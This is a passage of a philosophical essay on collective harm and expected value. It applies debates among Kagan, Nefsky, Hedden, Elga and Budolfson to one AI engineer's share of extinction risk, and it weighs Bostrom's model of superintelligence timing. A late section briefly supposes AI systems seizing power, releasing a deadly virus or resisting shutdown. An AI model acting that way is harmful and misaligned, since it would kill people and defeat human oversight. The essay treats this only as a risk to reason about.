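The first term covers the chance that my act sets off the trigger, in which case I do my share of good and cause all of the harm. The second covers the much larger chance that I do only the good. The sum is the average effect of everyone's acts. If the group does more harm than good, B is larger than g, and each member's act has a negative expected value. The result is the same with several smaller triggers, because each causes less harm but a person is more likely to set one off.

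This derivation assumes that I am as likely as anyone else to be at the threshold. Kagan then makes the assumption more exact, because a customer's place in the queue does not matter. If the shop sells 67 chickens in a day, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two after 66 sales. Even the 50th customer, whose purchase prompted the second order, made no difference, since the next customer would have prompted it instead. But if the shop sells exactly 50, any one of the 50 customers could have prevented the second order by staying away. So I need to know the chance that the day's total, including my purchase, is an exact multiple of 25. Without special information, I should treat all 25 possible remainders, when the total is divided by 25, as equally likely.

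Kagan admits that special information would change the verdict. He imagines receiving proof that the butcher reorders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. He would then know that buying one harms no chicken, and a consequentialist would have no objection, apart from side effects such as encouraging other buyers. But he says that nobody gets this kind of information in practice.

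### A thousand switches

Not all the problem cases are like the butcher's, so Kagan modifies Parfit's torturers to deal with the rest. A victim sits in a machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. Each switch adds so little current that the victim seems unable to tell whether it is on. He feels no pain when all the switches are off and is in agony when they are all on.

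Kagan asks the victim at each setting whether he is in pain. At zero he says no. If one switch never makes a difference to how he feels, he must also say no at every setting up to a thousand. But at a thousand he says yes, so his answer has to change somewhere, and at that point a single switch makes a difference.

Kagan expects the victim's answer to change subtly rather than jump from "no pain" to "pain". The victim might begin to hesitate, or he might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. An objector could say that such reports only let an observer infer a difference that the victim can't perceive. Kagan replies that the reports are the victim's spontaneous descriptions of his own experience, so if they differ, his experience differs. The victim might fail to distinguish 66 switches from 67 when he compares them directly, yet find that 67 feels different from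 zero while 66 doesn't.

If this is right, every collective harm of this kind contains triggers, and the expected-value argument applies to all such harms. Julia Nefsky denies that the series must contain a point where one more switch changes the pain. Even if Kagan is right that it must, he has shown only that some switch matters. To conclude that the expected effect of my switch is a thousandth of the pain, he must also assume that I am no less likely than anyone else to be at one of the points where the pain changes.

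### Mira's 40,000

The 10,000 staff together add 0.05 to the probability that everyone dies. If Mira's chance of being decisive is 1 in 10,000, her work adds 0.05 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 200,000, to that probability. With 8 billion lives at stake, that comes to 40,000 expected deaths.

On this estimate, her work almost certainly makes no difference, but people often condemn acts of this sort. In *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, Nye gives the examples of bouncing a ball around a nuclear missile's launch button for fun and shooting into an occupied building for target practice. Nye points out that people can object to such acts without being consequentialists, as long as they think that we have reason not to harm people and that this reason is stronger when the harm is more likely or larger. The same principle explains why it might be right to shoot into the building if that were the only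 way to stop a bomb.

Kagan says that consequentialism condemns acts with negative expected value, but he leaves open whether it forbids them, because most such acts turn out to do a little good and no harm. In Parfit's terms, Mira's work would be subjectively wrong but very probably not objectively wrong.

The figure of 40,000 is also her share of the total, which looks suspicious because Parfit and Kagan agree that counting shares is a mistake. Parfit's mine rescue shows how a person's share can equal the difference she can expect to make. A fifth rescuer who can see four people on the platform saves nobody by joining them, although her share is 20 lives. Suppose instead that she has to step onto the platform in the dark, and that the total including her is equally likely to be one, two, three, four or five, for all she knows. She makes a difference of 100 lives if it is four and none otherwise,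 so 20 is the right number of lives for her to expect to save, even though it was wrong when she could count the others.

### When one more person matters more or less than average

Mira, however, knows that roughly 10,000 people are doing this work, so she needs to know what the last of them adds. Economists call this the marginal effect, and it can be very different from the average.

Suppose that some minimum number of staff is needed to add the 5 points, and that a smaller number would add nothing. Mira then makes a difference only if the minimum is exactly 10,000. Her expected effect depends on what she believes about it:

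| What Mira believes about the minimum | Chance that she is decisive | Expected deaths if she stays |
|---|---|---|
| Any number from 1 to 10,000 is equally likely | 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Any number from 9,001 to 10,000 is equally likely | 1 in 1,000 | 400,000 |
| Probably about 6,000 (bell curve, standard deviation 1,000) | 1 in 7.5 million | About 50 |
| Probably about 6,000 (bell curve, standard deviation 500) | Practically none | Practically none |

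Her best guess is the same in the last two rows, so only her confidence in that guess clears her in the last row. That confidence would be hard to justify. If she thought there was even a 10 percent chance that she had no idea where the minimum lies and should use the first row, her expected effect would rise back to about 4,000 deaths.

Gradual diminishing returns reduce the expected harm from her work much less than a threshold that the others have already passed by a wide margin. If the added risk grew with the square root of the number of staff, the last person would add about half the average, or 20,000 expected deaths. If it grew with the square of that number, because researchers make each other more productive, the last person would add about twice the average.

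Two people can cast the same ballot with the same stakes and have very different expected effects on an election. Nye puts the average chance that one vote decides an American presidential election at 1 in 60 million, but uses 1 in 30 billion for a voter in Wyoming. The Wyoming voter's expected effect is 500 times smaller than the average voter's because everyone knows roughly how Wyoming will vote.

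For chickens the average is a good guess, because the butcher has a commercial reason to match his orders to his sales. For greenhouse gases, Nye describes a method from the philosopher Avram Hiller, who multiplies the total expected harm of all emissions by the fraction that comes from one act. By this method, a 40-kilometre Sunday drive takes about five hours from somebody's life. The average is also a good guess here, because a larger emission has proportionally more chance of crossing a harmful threshold, and nobody knows of anything else that makes one emission more dangerous than another. The gas also has centuries in which it could make the difference between a storm's floodwater staying behind a barrier and going over it. Mira knows much more about her own work than a driver knows about a puff of exhaust, and this knowledge could raise or lower her estimate.

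The size of the expected harm matters, not only whether it is above zero. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, argue that our reasons to contribute to something should be proportional to the good we can expect to do by contributing. Otherwise we couldn't explain why helping to organise a union deserves more of our time than arguing with hostile strangers on social media. If Mira's work causes 50 expected deaths, a small chance of doing something very good in the same job might outweigh them. To outweigh 40,000, the good would have to be 800 times as large or as likely.

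### What could one engineer tip?

AI development plausibly has some thresholds. For example, a large training run can fail, and one engineer's repair might determine whether the company has a usable model this month or has to start again.

A release date can work like the butcher's order. Suppose Mira's company approves releases at a meeting every four weeks, and without her a component would be ready one day later. On 27 days out of 28, it would still be ready for the same meeting. On the remaining day, it would miss the meeting and the release would slip by four weeks. The expected delay is 1/28 of 28 days, or one day. This calculation holds only if the release is waiting for her component, not somebody else's.

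A rival's decision to speed up is less predictable. The butcher orders 25 chickens because he has sold 25, but no such rule ties the size of a rival's reaction to the size of Mira's contribution. A slightly better result from her team might lead a rival to spend billions more, or it might change nothing because the rival had already decided to spend the money.

The distance between companies may be a threshold too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) suggests that the leading developer could use up its lead on extra precautions before releasing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thinks any such lead is currently a few months. If Mira works for the company in second place and helps it catch up by a day, the leader has one day less to spend on safety. If she works for the leader, the same effort gives it an extra day,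 though it may not use that day for safety.

### Bringing AI forward by a week

Several of these thresholds affect timing, so it helps to estimate how many expected deaths a change in timing would cause. Suppose that safety work advances steadily, so that a one-year delay in superintelligence would lower the chance that it kills everyone by 1 percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that would mean 80 million fewer expected deaths. Bringing superintelligence forward by one week would then add about 1.5 million expected deaths, and bringing it forward by one minute would add about 150. The "week or two" that Hinton allowed for his own influence would add between 1.5 and 3 million.

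Mira's influence is presumably smaller. If 10,000 people need five years to build the system, and the work divides perfectly between them, 9,999 people need about four and a half hours longer. At 1 point a year, that delay corresponds to about 40,000 lives. This matches the earlier figure because five years at 1 point a year make up the full 5 points.

### The lives that earlier AI might save

So far this covers only B in Kagan's formula, while Bostrom's paper is largely about g. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it goes well. If the only options were launching now and never launching, launching would give people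 more expected years of life even at a 97 percent risk of extinction, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is an expected 42 years.

Few people face that choice, and the more useful comparison is between launching now and launching later. If superintelligence ended all ordinary deaths at once, bringing it forward by a week would save about 1.19 million people who would otherwise have died that week. They benefit only if the launch goes well, so with a 5 percent risk the expected number is 1.13 million. The following table sets this against the cost of the added risk, in millions of expected lives for each week:

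| Assumptions | Lost through added AI risk | Saved by earlier AI | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year's delay cuts the risk by 1 point; 170,000 people die each day | 1.53 | 1.13 | 0.40 lost |
| A year's delay cuts the risk by half a point; 170,000 people die each day | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 saved |
| A year's delay cuts the risk by 1 point; 1 person in 40 dies each year | 1.53 | 3.64 | 2.11 saved |

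The sign flips between the first two rows because safety improves more slowly in the second. The third row has the same rate of safety progress as the first, but earlier AI still comes out better because of how Bostrom models mortality. He gives everyone a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, so that people have an average of 40 years left. That would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times as many as his own daily figure implies. The average is right, but the model puts too many of the deaths in the next few years, because most people with 40 years left are very unlikely to die next year. This makes short delays look worse than they are.

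Bostrom's formulas imply a simple test for whether to wait. A short delay raises average life expectancy if the yearly fall in AI risk is greater than

m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, p is the chance that launching now kills everyone, and m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch. With Bostrom's 1 in 40 for m₀, 1 in 1,400 for m₁ and 5 percent for p, the risk has to fall by at least 2.3 percentage points a year. If we instead calculate m₀ from the 170,000 daily deaths, a fall of about 0.7 points a year is enough. Our assumed fall of 1 point a year lies between the two.

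The calculation favors earlier AI in another way, by assuming that cures work and reach everyone as soon as the system exists. Bostrom himself expects that medical advances from slightly weaker AI would need years of trials and distribution. The calculation also counts each death equally, which is reasonable if successful AI would give everybody centuries, because an 85-year-old who dies a week before it arrives then loses about as much as a child does. If AI medicine added only a few years, most of the people it saved would gain much less than the people killed in a catastrophe would lose.

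The dispute over whether speeding up AI is good or bad is therefore mainly about how fast safety improves, and only partly about how dangerous AI is. In Bostrom's basic model, if launching now carries a 50 percent risk and waiting would never reduce it, it is best to launch at once. If the same risk shrinks by a tenth each year, it is best to wait 9.4 years. So Mira can't conclude that speeding up AI is harmful just because she thinks AI might kill everyone. She also has to think that people would use the extra time to make it safer. Even her stipulated 5 percentage points of added risk would be worth accepting, on the daily death figure, if the race brought superintelligence forward by more than about seven years.

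Bostrom suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly towards the capability and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, because he expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system. On this view, an hour saved early could be valuable if the company spends it on testing later. Mira has to judge whether her company would do that with a rival a few months behind.

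### Future people and consent

All of these figures count only people who already exist. In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several readers objected that extinction would also prevent every later generation. Bostrom replied that he didn't endorse the narrower view all things considered, but thought it worth working out as part of a more complicated ethics. One commenter recalculated a case with a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, for which Bostrom's model recommends waiting eight months. The commenter found that if people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, the wait grows to 11 years, and they can still expect to live about 1,000 years.

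If future people count fully, ordinary deaths matter much less to the timing, and the main reason for haste is that something else might destroy humanity first. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk to humanity if AI is more dangerous than other threats, such as synthetic biology, and to increase it if AI is less dangerous. But Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. For example, if a 3 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, a year's delay removes 0.3 percentage points. A 0.4 percent yearly risk of other catastrophes that safe AI would have prevented is enough to cancel that benefit. In Mira's case, where a year's delay removes one percentage point, the yearly risk of those catastrophes would need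 to be about 1 percent.

The surgery comparison is also weak because a patient decides about his own operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and he suspects that most people would turn down a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. Bostrom replied to a similar objection that one can study which choice would serve people's interests without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the research. But if Mira does the calculation and decides that faster is better, she is still helping to impose the gamble on billions of people who might refuse it.

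## What if no single contribution tips anything?

Kagan's estimate that Mira has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being decisive assumes that at some point one more contribution makes the outcome worse. *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*, Julia Nefsky's 2011 reply to Kagan, argues that there may be no such point. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarizes the paper as arguing that some acts have no chance of making a difference. If Mira's work is one of those acts, the expected deaths from it fall from 40,000 to zero.

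In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky argues that people who reject consequentialism also have to explain why someone should hold back when holding back helps nobody. She objects that expected value doesn't explain this, but she isn't trying to excuse anyone.

### What a change in the victim's answer proves

Kagan argued that when the victim of his thousand-switch torture machine changes his answer to the question "Are you in pain?", his experience must have changed too. Nefsky objects that the answer could change while the pain stays the same. Hedden agrees in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* (2020), suggesting that a stronger current might do slightly more damage to the victim's tissues, which might affect what he says without affecting what he feels. Kagan replies that the victim is simply describing his experience, but Hedden doubts that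 people can keep every other influence out of their descriptions, even if they try.

Nefsky adds that the victim can feel different without feeling worse. Hedden compares this to two things that look different but are equally red, because one is slightly tinged with green and the other with blue.

Nefsky also doubts that the latest switch must be the cause of the change. Imagine a meter that shows only whole kilovolts, while someone raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time. When the voltage is very close to one kilovolt, a small disturbance in the room could make the display jump from 0 to 1 at any moment. If it jumps, she thinks we can't say it would have stayed at 0 without the last nanovolt.

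Chappell answers this in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). If we hold the disturbance fixed, there is a lowest voltage at which the display would have jumped, so some nanovolt was necessary, even if someone added it much earlier. That seems right, and it also means that Mira could be decisive without being the last to contribute. But it doesn't help Kagan with the gap between what the victim says and what he feels.

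### Heaps and fish

There is an ancient puzzle behind this dispute. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains, one grain of wheat does not make a heap, and it seems that a single grain can never turn something that isn't a heap into one. So two grains don't make a heap either, nor do three, and if we carry on like this, a million grains don't. The puzzle arises for vague words, which have no clear boundary. "Painful" seems to be one of them:

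1. With no switches on, the victim's state is not painful.
2. With all thousand switches on, it is painful.
3. If his state is not painful at one setting, it is not painful at the next.

These can't all be true. Kagan in effect rejects the third, but one could "solve" the original puzzle the same way, by announcing that some particular grain makes the heap, and few people find that satisfying. Nefsky therefore accuses him of dismissing the paradox. Kagan also thought one catch too many makes a fish population crash, and Nefsky similarly replies that there may be no sharp boundary between a population that can replenish itself and one that can't.

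Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that Kagan's argument has serious flaws but thinks his conclusion still holds, because the best theories of vagueness all imply a threshold. On the epistemic view, for example, every vague word has a sharp boundary that we can't locate. Supervaluationists say that a statement is true if it is true wherever we might reasonably draw the boundary. Wherever we draw it, some switch crosses it, so it is true that some switch makes the state painful, although this isn't true of any particular switch. Gunnemyr objects instead that the threshold might be imperceptible, and if only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing it might do no morally relevant harm.

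Many people will still find a sharp boundary hard to believe in. Andersson and Werkmäster (2026) try to make it less surprising in *Resilience and Sorites in the Normative Domain and Beyond*. They suggest that a moral status can become gradually less resilient, meaning roughly that it takes less and less to change it, until it changes at a precise point.

Chappell thinks consequentialists can avoid the whole issue, because only our description of the fish is vague. The word "healthy" has no clear boundary, but each fish has a definite number of offspring. As the catch grows, either each extra fish caught makes the population slightly less able to recover, or an occasional one makes it much less able. Either way, it doesn't matter exactly when we stop calling the population healthy.

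Nefsky gives a good reply to part of this in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*. She grants that each car journey might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre, but she denies that a change in something harmful always changes the harm. An extra trillionth of a metre may not make any family hungrier. Chappell would presumably say that if a trillionth of a metre never mattered, a metre couldn't either. This applies the third step of the puzzle to hunger, so anyone making the argument has to show that harm comes in degrees and isn't vague at every level.

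Her best example of something vague at every level is fairness. Two poor communities have an equal claim to a large supply of clean water, and a committee divides it approximately evenly. Nefsky says that a few extra drops for one side don't make the division any less fair. A reader called Doug pressed Chappell on this case, arguing that only rough equality matters and that nobody should care about having exactly the same number of water molecules. Chappell admitted that this was a more compelling example. He suggested that every drop might make the division very slightly less fair, or that there might be a sharp line between fair and unfair which we can't know. He also said he doubts that fairness is fundamentally important, so the example is less of a problem for him than for most people.

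### A lottery over the settings

Hedden argues for Kagan's conclusion without relying on reports or on the word "painful". Like Parfit, he assumes that comparisons of pain are transitive, so if every setting were exactly as painful as the one before, agony would be exactly as painful as no pain. At least one step must therefore change how painful the victim's state is, whether or not the victim can tell.

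This argument differs from the heap argument because it doesn't depend on when the pain starts. The heap puzzle is hard because it seems obvious that adding one grain can't create a heap. Hedden thinks it is much less obvious that two neighbouring settings are *exactly* equally painful, since they might be only almost equally painful. He also rejects the idea that a difference has to be noticeable to matter. Some animals may be able to feel many levels of pain without being able to compare them, and it would be strange to conclude that it doesn't matter which level they feel.

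*Against the no-difference argument* (Elga 2023) offers an argument for people who doubt that the relation is transitive. A thousand people each decide whether to raise a hand, and the number of raised hands sets the power of a machine that causes one victim discomfort. If a fair lottery picks how many of the other 999 raise their hands, the power is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999 if you keep your hand down, and any number from 1 to 1,000 if you raise it. Each level from 1 to 999 has the same probability either way, so those levels cancel out. Raising your hand therefore replaces a one in a thousand chance of no discomfort with a one in a thousand chance of horrible discomfort, which is plainly worse for the victim.

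But if no level were worse than the one before it, raising your hand could never make the victim worse off, however the lottery turned out. Elga concludes that we have to give up either the claim that no single step makes things worse or the claim that an act is permissible whenever it is certain not to make the only person it affects worse off. The inefficacy argument needs both claims when it depends on steps that nobody can tell apart. Elga's argument doesn't assume any theory of vagueness, and it is hard to see what Nefsky could reject in it. However, it doesn't address the separate complaint that the chance of making a difference is too small to matter.

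### When no step is worse

Hedden still thinks Kagan is wrong to find a harmful step in every collective harm, because two outcomes can be "on a par", meaning neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. For example, you might be unable to rank a job in philosophy against a job in journalism, even if the philosophy job paid another $100. If the two jobs had been exactly equal, the extra $100 would have made the philosophy job better.

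Hedden applies this idea to an imaginary torture machine. Each switch makes the victim's pain a little more intense but also changes its type, from throbbing to burning or back. If a slightly stronger burning pain is on a par with a slightly weaker throbbing one, then no single switch makes the victim's state worse, although a thousand switches together make it far worse.

One theory of choice permits you to use a switch in this case, because you are certain that you won't bring about a worse outcome. Hedden prefers a theory called Prospectism, which handles unranked outcomes by considering every way of ranking them that respects the comparisons we are sure of. If refraining has a higher expected value on all of these rankings, using the switch is wrong. Suppose that there are n people and that the number of others who use their switches is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. The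 outcomes in between cancel, as they do in Elga's lottery, which leaves

EV(refrain) − EV(use) = (1/n) × (V(0) − V(n))

where V(k) is the value of the outcome if k people use their switches. Every acceptable ranking puts no switches above all n switches, so using one is wrong, even though it never makes things worse.

Hedden's other disagreement with Kagan is less important here because it concerns a case with infinitely many people, and AI companies have finite staffs. Each person in the case has a switch, and they all go to hell if infinitely many of them use it and to heaven otherwise. One switch can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so no one has any chance of making a difference, and expected value can't be used to show that anyone acts wrongly.

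Parity could easily arise in Mira's case. If she delays superintelligence by a few hours, some patients may die waiting for a cure, but humanity may also have a slightly better chance of surviving. We could compare these effects exactly by counting lives, but someone could reasonably doubt that any exact comparison is correct. On that view, the outcome with her contribution might be on a par with the outcome without it.

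Hedden's method can still give an answer if she isn't sure how many other people will do this work. Suppose she thinks that any number from 9,000 to 9,999 is equally likely. The same cancellation gives

EV(leave) − EV(stay) = (1/1,000) × (V(9,000) − V(10,000))

Mira may be unable to rank the outcomes with 9,999 and 10,000 contributors, but she only has to compare 9,000 with 10,000. If the added risk grows steadily with the number of staff, those thousand people add half a percentage point, or 40 million expected deaths, and a thousandth of that is again 40,000. If she knew the number of other contributors to within ten, she would have to compare 9,990 with 10,000, and the outcomes might again be on a par. If she knew the number exactly, Prospectism would let her stay whenever the outcomes with and without her were on a par.

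### Tiny chances and tiny differences

In later work, Nefsky puts more weight on a different doubt. She thinks that even if an act has some chance of making a difference, the chance is often so small that, for practical purposes, the act makes none. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell calls this "rounding to zero", the mistake Parfit warned about. But Nefsky relies partly on Mark Budolfson's argument that supply chains can make the chance much smaller than Kagan's average suggests, so she isn't just ignoring small numbers.

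Chappell replies in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that we can be sure we are far from a threshold only if other people's behaviour is predictable. Someone considering giving up meat for moral reasons has grounds to expect that others may soon do the same, so they should be less sure of what the total will be. Similarly, Mira's colleagues have read the same warnings she has, and if those warnings can move her to resign, she should be less confident that 9,999 people will stay.

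Nefsky also describes a case in which a thousand torturers share one victim, and each can expect to add only a fifth of a barely perceptible difference in pain. If each torturer also gets a nice back massage, the massage seems to outweigh the added pain, so the torture appears justified by its expected value. Chappell answers that a tiny increase in pain could be a serious harm if it lasted for decades. If the pain is brief, and the thousand massages really are worth more in total than the victim's suffering, the problem is whether many small pleasures can justify one person's agony. Consequentialists face that difficulty, but they would face it just as much if one person inflicted all the pain and shared out the massages.

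This seems a fair answer, and the example has little to do with Mira anyway. The pay of 10,000 engineers does not outweigh 400 million expected deaths. Anyone who thinks the race is worth its risks has to point to its benefits for everybody else.

### Ms. Lavish and Ms. Green

Nefsky's paper on climate change presents defenders of expected value with a dilemma. In its example, Ms. Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV along a scenic road most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat without air conditioning and mostly walks or cycles. She occasionally drives an old Toyota to the woods for a hike, and two years ago she flew to Italy.

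One drive may be so unlikely to affect the climate that its expected harm is less than the pleasure it gives. In that case, expected-value reasoning gives no reason to object to anything Ms. Lavish does. Its defenders sometimes reply that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a tiny change in the timing of emissions could cause a storm. Nefsky answers that such a change could just as easily prevent one, so these chances cancel. She allows that a drive could make things worse if global emissions happened to peak exactly at a harmful threshold, but she thinks this very unlikely.

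Alternatively, the expected harm of Ms. Lavish's Sunday drive may be large enough to make it wrong. But Ms. Green's trip to the woods might produce as much carbon dioxide and give her as much pleasure. The two trips would have the same expected value, so if Ms. Lavish's is wrong, Ms. Green's is too. Nefsky finds this conclusion far too strict.

Saying that Ms. Lavish does wrong more often doesn't help, because it still implies that Ms. Green does wrong when she goes hiking. Assuming that rare treats are more enjoyable doesn't help either, since Ms. Lavish may love her Sunday ritual and Ms. Green may have plenty of other pleasures. A defender could assess whole lifestyles rather than single trips, but on the usual version of the theory, a lifestyle can't be wrong if every act in it is fine. Nefsky thinks theories of complicity have the same trouble if they count every drive as taking part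 in a harmful system.

She suggests that we have an "imperfect" obligation to avoid the harmful kind of act, meaning that we must avoid it enough of the time. Ms. Green meets this obligation and Ms. Lavish doesn't. On this view, an engineer might be allowed to spend a month working on a frontier model if she spent the rest of her career on something harmless.

The dilemma is weaker for Mira because the expected harm from her work is so much larger. If her 40,000 expected deaths come from five years of work, at 230 days a year, each day accounts for about 35. Avram Hiller estimates that a Sunday drive takes about five hours from somebody's life. Even if Mira's total is only 50 expected deaths and each victim loses 40 years, one day of her work takes about 3,000 times as much life as the drive.

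Nefsky could answer that the probability is still tiny. On the higher estimate, one day of Mira's work has about a 1 in 230 million chance of leading to everyone's death. But if Ms. Green's trip to the woods had the same chance of killing everyone on Earth, it would not be excessive to ask her to hike closer to home. The strict verdict on her actual drive probably seems unreasonable because we expect so little harm from it, and not just because the harm is unlikely. If so, Nefsky's example gives Mira no reason to think that an occasional day of frontier work is fine.

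### Can expected value tell people what to do?

Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, object that threshold arguments can't produce categorical prescriptions, such as "never buy factory-farmed meat". They adapt a story by the philosopher Alastair Norcross in which a restaurant can make an especially good chocolate mousse only by torturing puppies. It works like Kagan's butcher shop: the manager tortures and kills one puppy after every ten orders, so a customer called Jill has a 1 in 10 chance of triggering a death. Expected value tells her to refrain only if

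(1/10) × (harm to the puppy) > (pleasure of the mousse) − (pleasure of a vegan chocolate bar)

In this example the answer seems obvious. But if her chance of triggering the harm were much lower and the harm stayed the same, the inequality might not hold. Aylsworth and Pham conclude that the argument can't justify the same instruction for everyone.

Expected value reasoning doesn't show that contributing to a collective harm is always wrong, but consequentialists never claimed it did, since they don't think lying is always wrong either. A critic of the AI race therefore can't use it to show that all 10,000 staff ought to resign, because a security engineer and a member of a training team may have very different effects. Mira can still use it to decide about her own job.

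Norcross has a more radical view. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), he denies that acts have a basic property of being right or required. He argues that there are only better and worse options, and stronger and weaker reasons to choose them. The paper replies to critics of his theory and doesn't discuss Nefsky or collective harm. But if he is correct, the objection fails, because the lack of a categorical prescription isn't a defect when morality contains none at the fundamental level.

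Kagan replies that calling an act required tells us something important, namely that the reasons for it are decisive. Elinor Mason, another critic, worries that nobody can be blameworthy for ignoring reasons that don't amount to a requirement. Norcross answers that calling a choice vastly worse than an alternative already condemns it, and that a society may have excellent reasons to blame people who make such choices.

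Norcross's approach suits someone with more than two options. Mira could resign, change teams, or stay and work more slowly. Norcross would have her rank these by their consequences, and he would say there is no further fact about which one morality demands. He would still say that staying was much worse than leaving if it meant 40,000 more expected deaths and no offsetting benefit.

### Extinction, pace and public control

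Vagueness matters much less for extinction than for heaps. People's deaths don't depend on where we draw the boundary of the word "extinct", and an AI system either releases a deadly virus on a particular day or doesn't. The causes of a release may be matters of degree, such as how capable the system is and how much work people have done to make it safe. But Chappell's answer about the voltmeter applies here too. If we hold everything else about that day fixed, the catastrophe will happen at some level of capability or some amount of missing safety work.

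A takeover could be less definite. AI systems might seize power in an afternoon, or governments and companies might hand over decisions for twenty years until people could no longer take them back. In that case, there might be no particular day on which humanity lost control. Even so, each attempt to shut down a dangerous system either succeeds or fails, and whether people live or die depends on the result.

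The line between adequate and inadequate safety testing is also vague. Suppose a company plans to test a model for 56 days, and 56 teams each ask to cut one day. No single cut makes adequate testing inadequate, but together they leave no testing at all. Now suppose the model has a fatal flaw that takes an unknown number of days to find, equally likely to be any number from 1 to 56. Whether the testers find the flaw has a definite answer even though "adequate" is vague, so each one-day cut has a 1 in 56 chance of being the one that lets the flaw through.

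The pace of development works in a similar way. On the earlier assumptions, Mira brings superintelligence forward by about four and a half hours. Even so short a time can matter, because safety research produces discoveries as well as gradual improvements. If it improved things only by imperceptible degrees, Nefsky might agree that a few hours can't matter. Suppose that one discovery would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, and that it is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten years. If the launch falls within that period, the chance that the discovery arrives during those four and a half hours is about 1 in 20,000. That adds about 1 in 200,000 to the risk of extinction, or 40,000 expected deaths, the same as if safety improved smoothly by 1 percentage point a year.

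Nefsky's remarks about chaos do count against some other ways of reaching a large number. Mira's work will have many accidental effects, such as changing which researchers meet at lunch. One of these meetings might eventually doom humanity, but another might save it, and she has no reason to expect more of the first kind. The same may be true of a rival's response to her team's results, if the rival could either rush ahead or become alarmed and slow down. She can count only effects she has reason to think do more harm than good. Losing time for safety research is one, if she is right that people would use the time well.

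Nefsky's critique is strongest if Mira's main worry is that the public will lose control over AI. Public control resembles the fair division of water, since people want enough of a say but have no exact amount in mind. It also has several parts, including what voters know, what courts can enforce and whether a government could stop a company, and nobody has a precise way to weigh these against each other. One engineer's work might therefore leave the public's position neither better nor worse, even though the work of 10,000 engineers leaves it much worse. Mira could still use Hedden's calculation if she were unsure how many others would stay. But if she knew the exact number, expected value might give her no reason to leave on the public's behalf, and she would need a reason that didn't depend on making a difference.

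## How far do slack and replacement shrink one researcher's effect?

The figure of 40,000 expected deaths treats Mira as an average member of a staff of 10,000. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people like her usually know enough to see that their effect is far below average. He is willing to grant Kagan that every collective harm has thresholds, but he argues that real systems also have slack, spare capacity that absorbs one person's choice before it affects the outcome.

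### Richard's T-shirts

Budolfson imagines Richard, who prints paper T-shirts and sells them online. They cost so little to make that he doesn't mind waste. He prints 20,000 at the start of each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour have the rest cheaply as stove fuel. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time.

The 18,001st sale is a threshold that would cause Richard to print 5,000 extra T-shirts. A customer who copied Kagan's reasoning might assume a 1 in 5,000 chance of making that purchase, and so expect to cause one extra T-shirt. But anyone who knows Richard's sales history knows he won't sell exactly 18,001. Suppose his monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000, with a standard deviation of 500. The chance of exactly 18,001 sales is then about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of one purchase is less than a ten-millionth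 of a T-shirt.

Defenders of expected value often say that when the chance of making a difference is smaller, the effect is larger if it happens. Budolfson answers that the effect has to grow in proportion to offset the smaller chance. In the T-shirt case, the chance is more than ten million times smaller than 1 in 5,000, but the effect is still only 5,000 T-shirts.

So he thinks it is a mistake to treat the total effect divided by the number of people as one person's expected effect. That would be reasonable for someone who knew only the average, but most people know more. Kagan had allowed that special information could clear a customer, but he thought nobody ever has it, so the two disagree about how much an ordinary person knows.

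### Cattle and power stations

Richard is unusually wasteful, so one could object that real businesses aren't like his. Budolfson replies that supermarkets and wholesalers also have meat that expires, which they sell for dog food or animal feed. He doesn't think the buffers need to be large. If a shopper can be sure there is some spare meat at every stage between the shop and the farm, the chance that one purchase affects the number of animals is tiny, like the chance that one vote decides an election when one candidate has a reliable lead.

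The farm may have slack too. Suppose one purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent. Budolfson says that American ranchers who own their land raise roughly as many cattle as they can afford to breed and feed, and that the sale price matters least to them. When conditions worsen, many feed the herd less or send it to slaughter early. Ranchers who lease government land mostly raise as many cattle as their grazing permits allow. So the extra cent would hardly change the size of any herd.

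He makes the same claim about electricity. If you switch off your lights, the effect on the local voltage is too small for the power company to measure, so he concludes that your expected effect on production is almost nothing. This example seems weaker than the others, because power stations have to match supply to demand from moment to moment, with little stored electricity to draw on. One household's use is part of the total demand that operators respond to, even if they don't notice it.

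### When slack leaves the average alone

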